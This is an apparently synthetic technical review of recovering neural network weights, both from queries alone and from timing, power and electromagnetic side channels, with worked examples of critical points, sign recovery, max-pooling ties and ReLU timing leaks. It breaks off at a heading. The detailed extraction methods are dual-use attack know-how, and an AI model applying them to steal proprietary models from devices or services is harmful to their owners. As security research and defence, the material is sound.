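# Side-channel recovery of neural network weights when layers are not fully connected

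## Background: layers, weights and leakage from hardware

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a long list of numbers that training has adjusted until the program does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph. Side-channel weight recovery is the attempt to reconstruct the weights by measuring the running time, power draw, electromagnetic emissions or memory accesses of the hardware that runs the network. The technique comes from cryptography, where researchers in the 1990s began using such measurements to extract secret keys from smart cards. An attacker who can also choose the network's inputs can combine its outputs with the measurements, and several attacks on neural networks depend on having both.

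Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* that researchers using only a network's answers had copied only simple, fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. Most image networks built for phones, cameras and small controllers instead reuse weights, leave out connections or contain layers with no weights, and each of these choices changes what there is to recover.

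### One neuron

The basic unit of a network, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products and adds a number called the bias. The result is its pre-activation. In most of the networks discussed below, the neuron then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is active if its pre-activation is positive and inactive if it is negative.

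Take a neuron with two inputs, weights 2 and −1 and bias −1, so that z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1.

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Pre-activation | State | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | active | 4 |
| (1, 3) | −2 | inactive | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | on the boundary | 0 |

The input in the last row is a critical point of this neuron, and attacks that work from queries hunt for such inputs.

A ReLU network's function bends only where a neuron's pre-activation is zero. As long as no neuron changes state, each one either passes its pre-activation on or outputs zero, so the network computes a single linear formula (strictly an affine one, because of the biases). When a neuron switches, a different linear formula applies. For example, the tiny network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0, rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1, and falls with slope −1 above 1. Its two bends are at the critical points of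 its two neurons. A full-sized network divides an input space of thousands of dimensions into regions with one linear formula in each, which makes its function piecewise linear. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) calls these regions ReLU cells. The bends matter most for recovering the weights, because a linear stretch alone gives little sign of which neurons produced it.

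Different weights can produce the same outputs, which limits what anyone can recover from outside. Multiplying the example neuron's weights and bias by 10 gives 20, −10 and −10, and raises its output at the input (3, 1) from 4 to 40. If the next layer's weight for that output is then reduced from 0.5 to 0.05, the contribution is still 2. The neuron's state also stays the same for every input, because multiplying by a positive number never moves a value across zero. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason why someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot make an exact copy. Reordering the neurons within a layer, or adding one that is never active, also leaves every output unchanged.

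The realistic target is therefore the neuron's signature, meaning its weights and bias up to one common factor. For the example neuron, (1, −0.5, −0.5) would be enough. The sign of the factor matters because a neuron with −2, 1 and 1 is inactive wherever the original is active, so attackers have to determine the sign in a separate step. Attacks that work from outputs or neuron states cannot recover the scale, but measuring the stored numbers could in principle distinguish 20 from 2.

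### Types of layer

A fully connected layer gives every neuron its own weight for every input. In matrix form, its pre-activations are Wx + b, where W has one row for each neuron. Such a layer needs a very large number of weights when the input is an image. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 input values. Each neuron would need that many weights.

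A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the input and computes one weighted sum at each position. Each neuron takes in only the patch under the filter, its receptive field, and the neurons at all positions share the same weights. The smallest useful example, which Tasou and colleagues work through, puts a 2 × 2 filter over a 3 × 3 image and gets four outputs. If the nine pixels are listed row by row, the matrix that does the same job looks like this:

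```
K11 K12  0  K21 K22  0   0   0   0
 0  K11 K12  0  K21 K22  0   0   0
 0   0   0  K11 K12  0  K21 K22  0
 0   0   0   0  K11 K12  0  K21 K22
```

A fully connected layer of this size would have 36 independent weights. In the convolution's matrix, 20 of the 36 entries are always zero and the other 16 repeat four numbers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) notes that one can rewrite any convolution as a matrix product. Algebraically, then, a convolution is a fully connected layer with many fixed zeros and repeated weights, and an attacker who knows where these are has far fewer unknowns to find.

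Images and intermediate results usually have several channels: red, green and blue at the input, and one per filter in later layers. A standard convolution filter covers all the channels of its patch. The networks in *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017), a family of small Google models for phones and embedded devices, split this work into two steps. A depthwise convolution applies one small filter to each channel separately. A pointwise convolution then mixes the channels, using filters that cover a single position. One example layer in the paper has 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels at both input and output. The counts below follow from those shapes and exclude biases.

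| Layer | Inputs per neuron | Weights in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100,352 | about 10 billion |
| Standard 3 × 3 convolution | 4,608 | 2,359,296 |
| Depthwise 3 × 3 convolution | 9 | 4,608 |
| Pointwise convolution | 512 | 262,144 |
| 2 × 2 pooling | 4 | 0 |

The depthwise and pointwise pair replaces about 2.36 million weights with 0.27 million. In the original MobileNet, the pointwise layers hold about 75% of the weights, the final fully connected layer 24% and the depthwise layers only 1%. An attack that recovered every layer except the final one would miss about a quarter of the weights.

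Batch normalization often comes between a convolution and its ReLU. During training, it rescales the pre-activations in each channel using the mean and spread of the current batch, then applies a learned multiplication and shift. When the finished network runs, batch normalization uses stored averages of the mean and spread instead (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*). These averages and the learned multiplier and shift are all constants, so the step is linear.

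Pooling shrinks a grid by replacing each small window with one number. For a window holding 1, 5, 0 and 2, average pooling gives 2 and max pooling gives 5. Neither has any weights for an attacker to recover. Every value in the window affects the result of average pooling, but max pooling keeps only the largest, so a neuron can change state without affecting later layers.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

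Engineers call a computation sparse if it has a lot of zeros in it. For weight recovery it matters where the zeros come from.

The positions of the zeros in the convolution matrix above follow from the size of the filter and the way it moves, so anyone who knows the architecture can write them down without measuring anything.

An engineer prunes an ordinary layer by deleting weights that contribute little to the result. Unstructured pruning can delete any individual weight, so the positions of the remaining weights vary from model to model and are part of the secret. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters, and Tasou and colleagues observe that in practice it tends to leave a smaller network with ordinary dense layers. Intermediate schemes include the 2:4 pattern, which keeps two weights in every group of four and can run faster on some Nvidia processors. In all of these schemes,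 the deleted weights stay deleted for every input.

Inactive ReLU neurons output zero, and which neurons are inactive changes with the input. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), an earlier survey, calls this kind of sparsity "ephemeral" and sparsity of the model itself "structural". Ephemeral sparsity can involve far more numbers than structural sparsity. Tasou and colleagues cite a layer near the start of the image network Inception-V3 that has 9,216 weights but takes in and puts out about 1.4 million activations.

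Hardware designers may save time by skipping multiplications by pruned weights or zero activations. The running time or memory traffic then depends on where the zeros are. An observer may learn the fixed layout of a pruned layer or the states of its neurons for one input, and these two kinds of information require different attacks.

### What counts as a copy

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and often turns the scores into probabilities. In the soft-label setting, the attacker sees the scores or probabilities. In the hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the predicted class, and so cannot distinguish the scores (2, 1, −1) from (20, 10, −10), or tell whether the same amount has been added to every score. The hard-label setting is much harder for the attacker, but Ito and colleagues consider it more realistic because services do not usually show users raw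 scores.

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two aims of stealing a model, task accuracy and fidelity. Task accuracy is the share of inputs that the copy labels correctly. Fidelity, the aim of weight recovery, is the share on which the copy and the original predict the same class, right or wrong. If the original mistakes a truck for a ship, a copy with perfect fidelity makes the same mistake, which lowers its accuracy. A network trained from scratch on similar pictures may be just as accurate as the original but have quite different weights and make different errors.

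Perfect fidelity on every possible input is functional equivalence. Carlini and colleagues use a version with two tolerances. Networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr<sub>x∈S</sub> [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is how far apart the two outputs may be, and δ is the share of inputs on which they may be further apart than that. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the outputs are within 0.01 of each other on at least 99.9% of inputs. The formula needs numerical outputs, so for hard labels Ito and colleagues ask instead that the predicted classes agree with probability at least 1 − ε. (Their ε does the work of δ in the formula above.)

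Any such percentage depends on which inputs the researchers tested. Coqueret and colleagues copy classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and measure agreement over its 10,000 test images. Ito and colleagues use 100,000 inputs of random Gaussian noise, so the two papers' scores are not comparable. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even when both sets of weights are known. NP-hard problems have no known efficient general solution, so researchers test a sample of inputs instead.

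### How hardware leaks

A side channel is an effect of a computation, other than its intended output, that carries information about the computation or its data. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret et al., 2024), a survey of attacks on neural networks, divides side channels into physical ones, such as timing, power and electromagnetic emission, and logical ones, such as the pattern of memory accesses.

Timing leaks information when a program takes a different path, or skips some work, depending on its data. Power leaks information because a digital circuit draws current when its transistors switch, and the number that switch depends on the values passing through (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025, *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*). The same currents create changing magnetic fields, which a small probe near the chip can pick up. Memory traffic consists of the addresses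 a processor uses and the amount of data it moves, and encrypting the data does not necessarily hide either. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) cites work that reconstructed encrypted models from their access patterns.

A trace is a recording of one of these signals during a single run of the network. To recover data from a trace, an analyst needs a rule that links stored values to the size of the signal. Under the Hamming weight model, the signal is proportional to the number of 1s in a value's binary form. Under the Hamming distance model, it is proportional to the number of bits that flip when one value replaces another. Suppose a register, a small storage cell inside the processor, holds 00000111 (7) and then receives 00001000 (8). The new value has a Hamming weight of 1, and the Hamming distance between the two values is 4 because the last four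 bits all change.

Even a perfect reading of a byte's Hamming weight can leave many possible values. For example, 70 of the 256 possible bytes have a Hamming weight of 4. Analysts therefore combine traces from many runs with different inputs. One method is correlation power analysis, which tests guesses at a secret value against the traces.

The way a computer stores negative numbers can make their sign easier to detect through a side channel. Integers normally use two's complement, and *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) includes a table of it for four-bit numbers, in which 1 is 0001 and −1 is 1111. This small change in value raises the Hamming weight from 1 to 4. Many networks use floating-point numbers, which store the sign in a single bit, so the effect is much weaker unless a later operation spreads that bit across others. The sign matters because it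 determines the state of a ReLU neuron, which is just the sign of its pre-activation.

Both models are simplifications, so how well they fit has to be measured. *Towards Automated Detection of Single-Trace Side-Channel Vulnerabilities in Constant-Time Cryptographic Code* (2023) reports that on several common microcontrollers, including ones with ARM Cortex-M0 and Cortex-M4 processors, power consumption moved steadily in one direction as the Hamming weight rose. *Guess My Weight* (2026) reports figures for a neural-network operation, the multiplication of an input by a weight in 32-bit floating point. At five selected moments in the trace, the correlation between power and the Hamming weight of the product was between 0.74 and 0.93 in absolute value. Squared, these correlations suggest that the Hamming weight accounted for roughly 55% to 86% of the variation in power. That is a strong signal,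 but these were the best moments. The first 400 or so samples of the same window showed almost no correlation, as expected, because the multiplication had not yet begun.

To compute a whole neuron, the processor typically takes the inputs one at a time and adds each product of weight and input to a running sum. Qaiss and colleagues model the leakage at each step as either the Hamming weight of the current sum or its Hamming distance from the previous one. Each reading depends on all the weights used so far, so an error in recovering an early weight can cause errors in later ones.

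### The attacker, and what a copy is for

The usual target is an edge device, which runs the network itself instead of sending data to a distant server. Examples include smart cameras, drones and medical instruments. The manufacturer offers no way to read out the weights, but the customer has physical access to the chip that holds them. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. Shared cloud servers also leak, mostly through timing and memory caches, but measuring power or emission usually requires getting close to the chip.

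Coqueret and colleagues state a typical threat model, a description of what the attacker has and knows. Their attacker has physical access to the device and can record its electromagnetic emission while it processes inputs the attacker chooses. The attacker sees only hard labels, and knows the architecture but has none of the training data. Unlike many other attacks, theirs does not require a profiling device, an identical machine that the attacker fully controls and uses to learn what the leakage looks like.

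It is fairly safe to assume that the attacker knows the architecture, because many products use published designs and other researchers have identified layer types and sizes from traces. Every attack on the weights in the Horváth survey either assumed the architecture was known or recovered it along the way. It is less realistic to assume that the attacker can choose inputs freely. Query methods in particular may require arbitrary real numbers at the first layer, but in a real camera the input first passes through the lens, the sensor and the preprocessing software. The common threat model also assumes that the device has no countermeasures.

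Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives for extracting a model: theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the model's abilities without paying for the data, experiments and training. Reconnaissance prepares a further attack. For example, Carlini and colleagues mention that an attacker who has the weights of a face recognition model may be able to reconstruct recognizable pictures of people in its training data.

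The further attack that researchers test most often is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network predicts the wrong class. The efficient ways of finding such alterations use the network's gradients, which show how the output responds to each input value. Computing gradients requires the weights, so an attacker with a copy of the network can find the alterations on the copy and then try them on the original. The copy need not be exact. When Coqueret and colleagues copied a shortened MobileNet, the copy agreed with the original on 88.4% of test images, and more than 95% of the adversarial examples made on the copy also worked on the original.

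## Recovering weights from queries alone, and why pooling and convolution make it harder

An attacker who cannot measure the hardware can still recover weights by choosing inputs and studying the network's outputs. Cryptographers have developed most of the methods since 2020, first for attackers who see scores and later for those who see only labels. Side-channel attacks reuse much of the same geometry. Query-only results are also the natural baseline for judging these attacks, since a side channel is worth using only if it reveals something that queries do not, or reveals the same information with fewer resources.

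### From critical points to a signature

A neuron's critical points form the border between the inputs that make it active and those that leave it inactive. For the neuron with pre-activation 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, the border is a straight line. With n inputs it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = 0.

Enough points on the hyperplane determine the weights and bias up to a common factor, whose sign is also unknown. Two points are enough for the example neuron. The points (1, 1) and (0, −1) give the equations w₁ + w₂ + b = 0 and −w₂ + b = 0, so b = w₂ and w₁ = −2w₂. The signature is therefore (1, −0.5, −0.5).

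A later-layer neuron's border is flat in the space of that layer's inputs, but in the space of the network's inputs it bends wherever it meets the border of an earlier neuron. Attackers therefore start with the first layer and work forwards. Once they know the first layer, they can compute its outputs for any input and treat those as the inputs of the second.

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2020 how to do this for networks with several hidden layers when the attacker sees exact scores. Along a straight path through the input space, a score changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches, and then the slope jumps. At the jump, the attacker takes a small step δ in each direction and computes

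f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x).

The result is zero on a linear stretch. At a critical point it is g·|w·δ|, where w is the neuron's list of weights and g is the neuron's effect on the score. For the example neuron at the critical point (1, 1), with g = 1, a step of 0.1 in x₁ gives 0.2 and a step of 0.1 in x₂ gives 0.1, so the first weight is twice the second in absolute value. A step of 0.1 in both gives 0.1, whereas weights of the same sign would give 0.3. The weights therefore have opposite signs, and their ratio is 2 to −1.

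The 2020 attack was about a million times more precise than earlier ones and needed a hundredth of the queries. Its largest target had about 100,000 parameters (weights and biases) but only one hidden layer, with 128 neurons. The method depends on differences between nearly equal numbers, so it needs scores with many digits. The attacks of this period assumed 64-bit precision.

### The missing sign

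A signature doesn't determine which side of the hyperplane is active, and a wrong choice corrupts every later calculation that uses the neuron's output. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs in a layer. The number of combinations doubles with each added neuron, from 1,024 for ten neurons to about 10⁷⁷ for 256.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this bottleneck in 2024 with a technique they called the neuron wiggle. At a critical point of the target neuron, the attacker changes the input slightly in the direction that moves the neuron's pre-activation most, then in the opposite direction. The neuron passes the change on when it is active and blocks it when it is inactive, so the output tends to move more on the active side. Other neurons also react and can mask this difference, so the attacker repeats the test at many critical points. According to Coqueret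 and colleagues, the technique recovered the signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each.

### Hard labels and dual points

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that the 2020 and 2024 papers both describe hiding the scores as a defence, then presents an attack that works without them. The target networks have a single output and two classes, so each query shows only whether the output is above zero. The computation grows roughly as n × 2^(n² + n + k) for n hidden neurons in k layers. Leaving out constant factors, this is about 17 million steps for four neurons in two layers, and about 5 × 10³⁴ for ten. The experiments used at most four hidden neurons.

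In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues reduced the computation to a manageable size in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. They use the shape of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie. An attacker can find a point on it by repeatedly halving the distance between an input that the network labels "dog" and one that it labels "car".

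As long as no neuron changes state, the boundary is flat. When it crosses a neuron's hyperplane, it normally changes direction. To see why, suppose that the gap between two scores is

ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + x₂ − 2,

where the first term comes from the example neuron and the rest from other parts of the network. While the neuron is inactive, the gap is zero along the horizontal line x₂ = 2. While it is active, the gap simplifies to 2x₁ − 3, which is zero along the vertical line x₁ = 1.5. The boundary therefore runs horizontally, turns a corner at (1.5, 2) and continues vertically. The corner is a critical point of the neuron, since 2 × 1.5 − 2 − 1 = 0. Points that are on both a decision boundary and a neuron's hyperplane are dual points, and they let the attacker find critical points without ever seeing a score.

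The attacker can also use the corner to learn about the neuron's weights. The gap changes at rates (0, 1) on the inactive side and (2, 0) on the active side, and the difference, (2, −1), is the neuron's weights. But the attacker can get only the direction of each stretch of boundary from labels, which gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) without the scale of each needed for the subtraction. A second corner on the same neuron's line removes this ambiguity, because two points determine a line. With more inputs, two flat patches of boundary meet along a fold, and the attacker needs at least two folds from the same neuron to determine its hyperplane.

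To recover a neuron's sign, the 2025 attack starts at a dual point, moves along the decision boundary in both directions, and measures the distance to where a neuron in a later layer switches. This distance tends to be shorter on the side where the target neuron is active and passes its changes on. Because that isn't always true, the attack combines results from 100 to 1,000 dual points for each neuron.

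The main demonstration was on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. It was a big step up from four neurons, but it did not use labels alone. Ito and colleagues point out that the experiments on trained networks computed the boundary's direction from the weights and read the neuron states from inside the network. The demonstration also skipped sorting the dual points by neuron, which its authors expected to take weeks. It is good evidence for the geometry, but weaker evidence of what an outsider could do to a network of that size.

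### Sorting the evidence

The attacker cannot tell from scores or labels which neuron caused a bend, so they must group the points that come from the same neuron before solving for any weights. The 2025 method tests whether a single hyperplane could contain two folds, which requires a heavy matrix calculation for each pair. A million dual points make about half a trillion pairs.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (the first author is a different Chen), found a much cheaper test. Let n₁ and n₂ be the directions perpendicular to the boundary on either side of a bend, each scaled to length 1. Their approximate signature vector is

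v = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂,

or n₁ with the part that points along n₂ taken away. In the two-input example this gives (1, 0), which is 27 degrees away from the true direction (2, −1). The estimate improves as the number of inputs grows, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For an idealized network with 256 inputs to each neuron, the error bound in the paper corresponds to an angle of about 5 degrees. If the vectors from two dual points are almost parallel, the points very probably belong to the same neuron, and checking this takes a single multiplication of two lists of numbers.

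Sorting 2,000 dual points this way took 68 seconds. The older test took almost 12 hours on 200 points, and the team estimates it would take 847 hours on 2,000. The vectors were less reliable in a network with only 64 neurons per layer, where the team used a slower check for the middle layers. Using only labels, they recovered the signatures of that network's first two hidden layers and of 26 of the 64 neurons in the third. The third layer took nearly five billion queries.

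Deeper layers have another sorting problem. At any input, about half the neurons in the previous layer are inactive and send zeros to the target neuron, so its weights on them have no effect and the attacker recovers only part of the signature. Suppose one critical point gives (2, −1, ?, 4) and another gives (?, −2, 3, 8). The shared entries in the second are twice those in the first, so the attacker can double the first and merge the two into (4, −2, 3, 8).

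Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that pieces which agree in this way can come from a later layer, although the 2020 attack assumed they had to come from the layer under attack. If the same neurons of the target layer are active at two critical points, that layer performs the same linear calculation at both. From the target layer's inputs, a neuron in a later layer then looks like a neuron with one fixed set of weights, so the pieces agree and the attacker adds a neuron that does not exist. The repaired method still needed scores. Coqueret and colleagues credit it with recovering 95% of the weights in each layer of a network with eight hidden layers, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. Earlier methods had got no further than the third layer.

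### Neurons that almost never switch

All of these methods need the target neuron to change state at some input the attacker can find, but some neurons hardly ever change state. An always-off neuron has a negative pre-activation and outputs zero for nearly every input, so a copy can usually omit it. An always-on neuron is a much bigger problem because it affects everything that follows but causes no bend.

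Suppose a neuron computes 0.1a + 0.1b + 10. If it is in the first layer, an attacker who can send any numbers can reach its hyperplane with a = b = −50. If it is in a later layer, a and b are the outputs of earlier ReLU neurons and cannot be negative, so the pre-activation is always at least 10 and no input to the network can switch the neuron off.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) shows that a single neuron that is always or almost always active can stop the hard-label attack from moving on to the next layer. Ignoring the neuron causes significant errors. Getting such a neuron to switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper, so the number of queries can grow exponentially with depth rather than polynomially.

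Such neurons do turn up in ordinary networks, and one that is always on is enough to block the standard method. Carlini and colleagues expected their attack to fail only in extreme situations that are unlikely in normally trained networks. In one MNIST network with 128 neurons per layer, Ito and colleagues had to exclude only two of the 512 neurons in layers 2 to 5 because they were permanently on or off. In a version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for reading digits, another attack could not recover about 7% of the weights in the first fully connected layer because of neurons like these.

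Ito, Miura and Todo propose cross-layer extraction to recover the weights of an always-on neuron. The hyperplanes of neurons in the next layer depend on the always-on neuron's output, and therefore on its weights, so an attacker can infer the missing weights from those hyperplanes. Side-channel attacks need their own method for neurons that rarely switch.

In 2026 the same team combined the pieces into a complete attack on trained networks, using only labels. They replaced the boundary walk with the cosine method, a new way of finding signs that needs no extra queries. The method works because the boundary's direction on the active side includes a contribution from the neuron's own weights. In the corner example, the weights are (2, −1). The squared cosine of the angle between them and the boundary's direction is 0.8 on the active side and 0.2 on the inactive side. A single corner could give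 the wrong sign, but over many dual points the cosines are more spread out on the active side. With 50 dual points per neuron, Ito and colleagues got 506 of 510 signs right.

The complete attack covered networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained on MNIST or on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random inputs. These networks have at most 96 hidden neurons, compared with 832 in the 2025 demonstration, which also used information from inside the network.

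### Convolution and average pooling

The attacks described so far target fully connected networks. In principle, convolution should make little difference, because it is algebraically a special case of a fully connected layer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues said in 2024 that their method would work on convolutional networks without modification, according to *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The same argument applies to average pooling, because averaging is linear and so neither adds nor hides bends.

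Repeated weights complicate the measurements. Changing one pixel changes several neurons at once, because their receptive fields overlap. But repeated weights also help, because every position of a filter provides data on the same few weights. The first convolution in LeNet-5 has 4,704 neurons but only 150 weights, in six filters of 25. An attacker who fails to find a critical point for one neuron can use any of the 783 others that share its filter.

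Several groups have recovered convolutional networks from labels alone. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026) did so for networks with average pooling, including LeNet-5. The largest relative error in any parameter was about five parts in a million.

Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks…*, extended the attack to copy the complete network. They assume the attacker knows the architecture and the network uses ReLU and average pooling. The attack finds dual points, combines the evidence for each channel into a shared signature, chooses the signs and then moves to the next layer. To choose the signs, it searches a shortlist of candidates, which they assume still includes the right combination. They tested one- and two-dimensional networks for MNIST and colour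 networks for CIFAR-10, and every copy predicted the same class as the original for all test inputs.

That result is the strongest evidence that a convolutional network can be recovered from hard labels without a side channel. Coqueret and colleagues gave the lack of such results as a main reason for measuring the hardware. That reason no longer fully holds for average pooling, because labels are sufficient for at least some networks that use it if the attacker can send enough precise inputs. Li and colleagues also found that their copies kept the owner's watermark, a set of planted responses that can serve as proof of ownership and so expose an accurate copy as stolen.

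### Why max pooling hides a bend

Max pooling makes weights harder to recover because it keeps only the largest value in each window. If a 2 × 2 window contains neurons with outputs 3, 0 and 0, and the fourth neuron is just crossing zero, the pooled output stays at 3, so the crossing has no effect on it.

| Fourth neuron's pre-activation | Its output | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
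| −0.2 | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 3 |

With average pooling, the result starts to rise as soon as the neuron becomes active, and the attacker can look for the bend this causes. With max pooling, the result stays at 3, so the neuron's switch doesn't affect any later layer and can't be detected from the scores or the decision boundary.

A neuron's critical point is visible through max pooling only if all the other neurons in its window are inactive. If each were active half the time, independently of the rest, this would happen at one in eight critical points for a 2 × 2 window and one in 256 for a 3 × 3 window. Neighbouring neurons in a real network tend to respond to similar inputs, so the true rates will differ, but larger windows should generally hide more critical points.

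Max pooling also creates bends that ReLU doesn't cause. If two neurons in a window output 3 and 2.9 and a small change to the input reverses their order, the window starts to output the other neuron's value. The network's function bends there, although neither neuron has switched on or off. An attacker who mistakes this bend for a neuron's hyperplane will compute the wrong weights.

Coqueret and colleagues show both effects with a small two-class network that has one hidden layer of four neurons. They plot its decision boundary together with the four hyperplanes. Without pooling, the boundary turns only where it meets one of them. They then add max pooling and retrain the network, with similar accuracy. The turns no longer match the hyperplanes, so the points that the 2025 method would pick out as dual points are not critical points of any neuron. The method for fully connected networks therefore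 fails if the attacker applies it unchanged, for the reasons in the table above, though one small network cannot show how often this happens in larger ones.

### Using the ties

Two groups independently found that the extra bends can be useful. Both of their attacks need the network's output scores and use inputs at which two neurons tie for the maximum. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) call these inputs pooling switching points in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026) tested their method on a compact network for CIFAR-10 in *Model Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling*.

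A tie is informative because the two neurons share a filter. Take a filter with the two weights (K₁, K₂) = (2, −1), sliding along three input values, with one pooling window covering both positions. At the input (3, 2, 0), the first position gives 2 × 3 − 2 = 4 and the second gives 2 × 2 − 0 = 4. An attacker who sees the tie but does not know the filter can write

3K₁ + 2K₂ + b = 2K₁ + 0K₂ + b,

which simplifies to K₁ + 2K₂ = 0. The second weight is therefore −0.5 times the first. A 5 × 5 filter for one channel has 25 weights, so the attacker needs 24 independent equations of this kind to fix it up to a common factor.

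The bias is the same on both sides of a tie, so it cancels out and ties can never reveal it. To recover the bias, the attacker needs just one critical point that max pooling does not hide. That point also gives the sign, because the neuron is visible there only if all the others in its window have negative pre-activations, and normally only the correct sign makes them negative. In the experiments, ties were far more common than visible critical points and gave more accurate weights, so the combined attack uses ties for nearly everything.

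The same group then extended the idea to hard labels in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced approximate signature vectors. They look for places where a tie, or a visible critical point, coincides with a decision boundary, and they group the points by filter instead of by neuron. Their paper compares three attacks on LeNet-5:

| Attack | Pooling | Attacker sees | Layers recovered | Queries | Hours |
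|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | max | scores | both convolutions | about 160 million | 42 |
| Chen and colleagues | max | labels | both convolutions | about 2.1 billion | 13 |
| Sun and colleagues | average | labels | second convolution | about 5.4 billion | 191 |

The times in the first and last rows come from the original papers, so different equipment may explain part of the difference in times. Query counts are easier to compare than times. Hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries for max pooling by about 13, but it did not protect the convolutional layers.

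### What queries still require

Most query-only attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. Liu and colleagues removed this assumption for convolutional layers by inferring the structure from the recovered vectors. If a vector is zero everywhere except in one 3 × 3 patch, it comes from a 3 × 3 filter. If its non-zero entries cover two shifted patches, it comes from a max-pooling tie. If it has no zeros, the layer is fully connected. The distances between patches show how far the filter moves at each step. The method identified the architecture of every network they tested, both from scores and from labels, and needed only a few more queries.

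The attacks also need very small input steps and high-precision calculation, because the attacker has to locate bends accurately. A camera that delivers each colour value as one of 256 levels does not allow such small steps, and in a network that calculates with 8-bit numbers, values change in jumps instead of smoothly.

The number of queries may be an even bigger obstacle. At ten images per second, the 2.1 billion queries for LeNet-5 would take more than six years. They would recover 2,550 convolutional weights, whereas one standard convolution in the MobileNet example has about 2.36 million. An online service that processes many requests at once is therefore a more plausible target than a small device. With physical access to a device, an attacker can also avoid the masking problem by measuring the neuron's state directly, because the chip still computes the neuron's ReLU even when max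 pooling discards the result.

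## Telling from a trace whether a neuron is active

To compute ReLU, a processor must determine whether the pre-activation is positive or negative. A small chip usually does this one neuron at a time, so each neuron's state may show up at its own moment in a trace, regardless of what later layers do with the output. The attacker can also identify the neuron from the timing, without having to sort points by neuron as the query-only attacks must. How clearly the state shows depends mostly on how the programmer wrote the ReLU.

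### When the running time depends on the sign

The obvious way to program ReLU is to compare the number with zero, then jump to one instruction if it is positive and another if it is not. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* that this leaks because the two routes may contain different instructions, and because the chip fetches instructions in advance, which can make the jump's timing depend on whether the processor takes it.

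Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021), in *Leaky Nets*, found such differences on three kinds of microcontroller and used them to recover weights. They set all but one of a first-layer neuron's inputs to zero, so that the pre-activation was just wx + b, then raised the remaining input, x, from 0 to 255 and noted where the ReLU's running time changed. In their example, with a bias of about −50.9, the change came at x = 196 for a weight of 0.260 and at x = 173 for a weight of 0.295. An attacker sees only these two values of x, but each is roughly −b/w, where the pre-activation crosses zero. The second weight must therefore be about 196/173 = 1.13 times the first, close to the true ratio of 1.14. When no crossing occurred for x between 0 and 255, they held a second input at 255 to bring one within range.

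The attack used only whole-number inputs, such as a camera might supply, whereas query-only attacks need to vary the input in much finer steps. Whole-number inputs limit precision, so for floating-point weights Maji and colleagues got the finer digits from a separate timing leak in the multiplications. On a two-layer network for MNIST digits, all the recovered weights and biases were within 1% of the true values. When the network stored its weights as small integers, the timing of the ReLU alone was enough to recover them exactly.

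The timing leak is well known, but Coqueret and colleagues point out that popular open-source software for microcontrollers still includes versions of ReLU whose running time varies.

### Equal time, unequal bits

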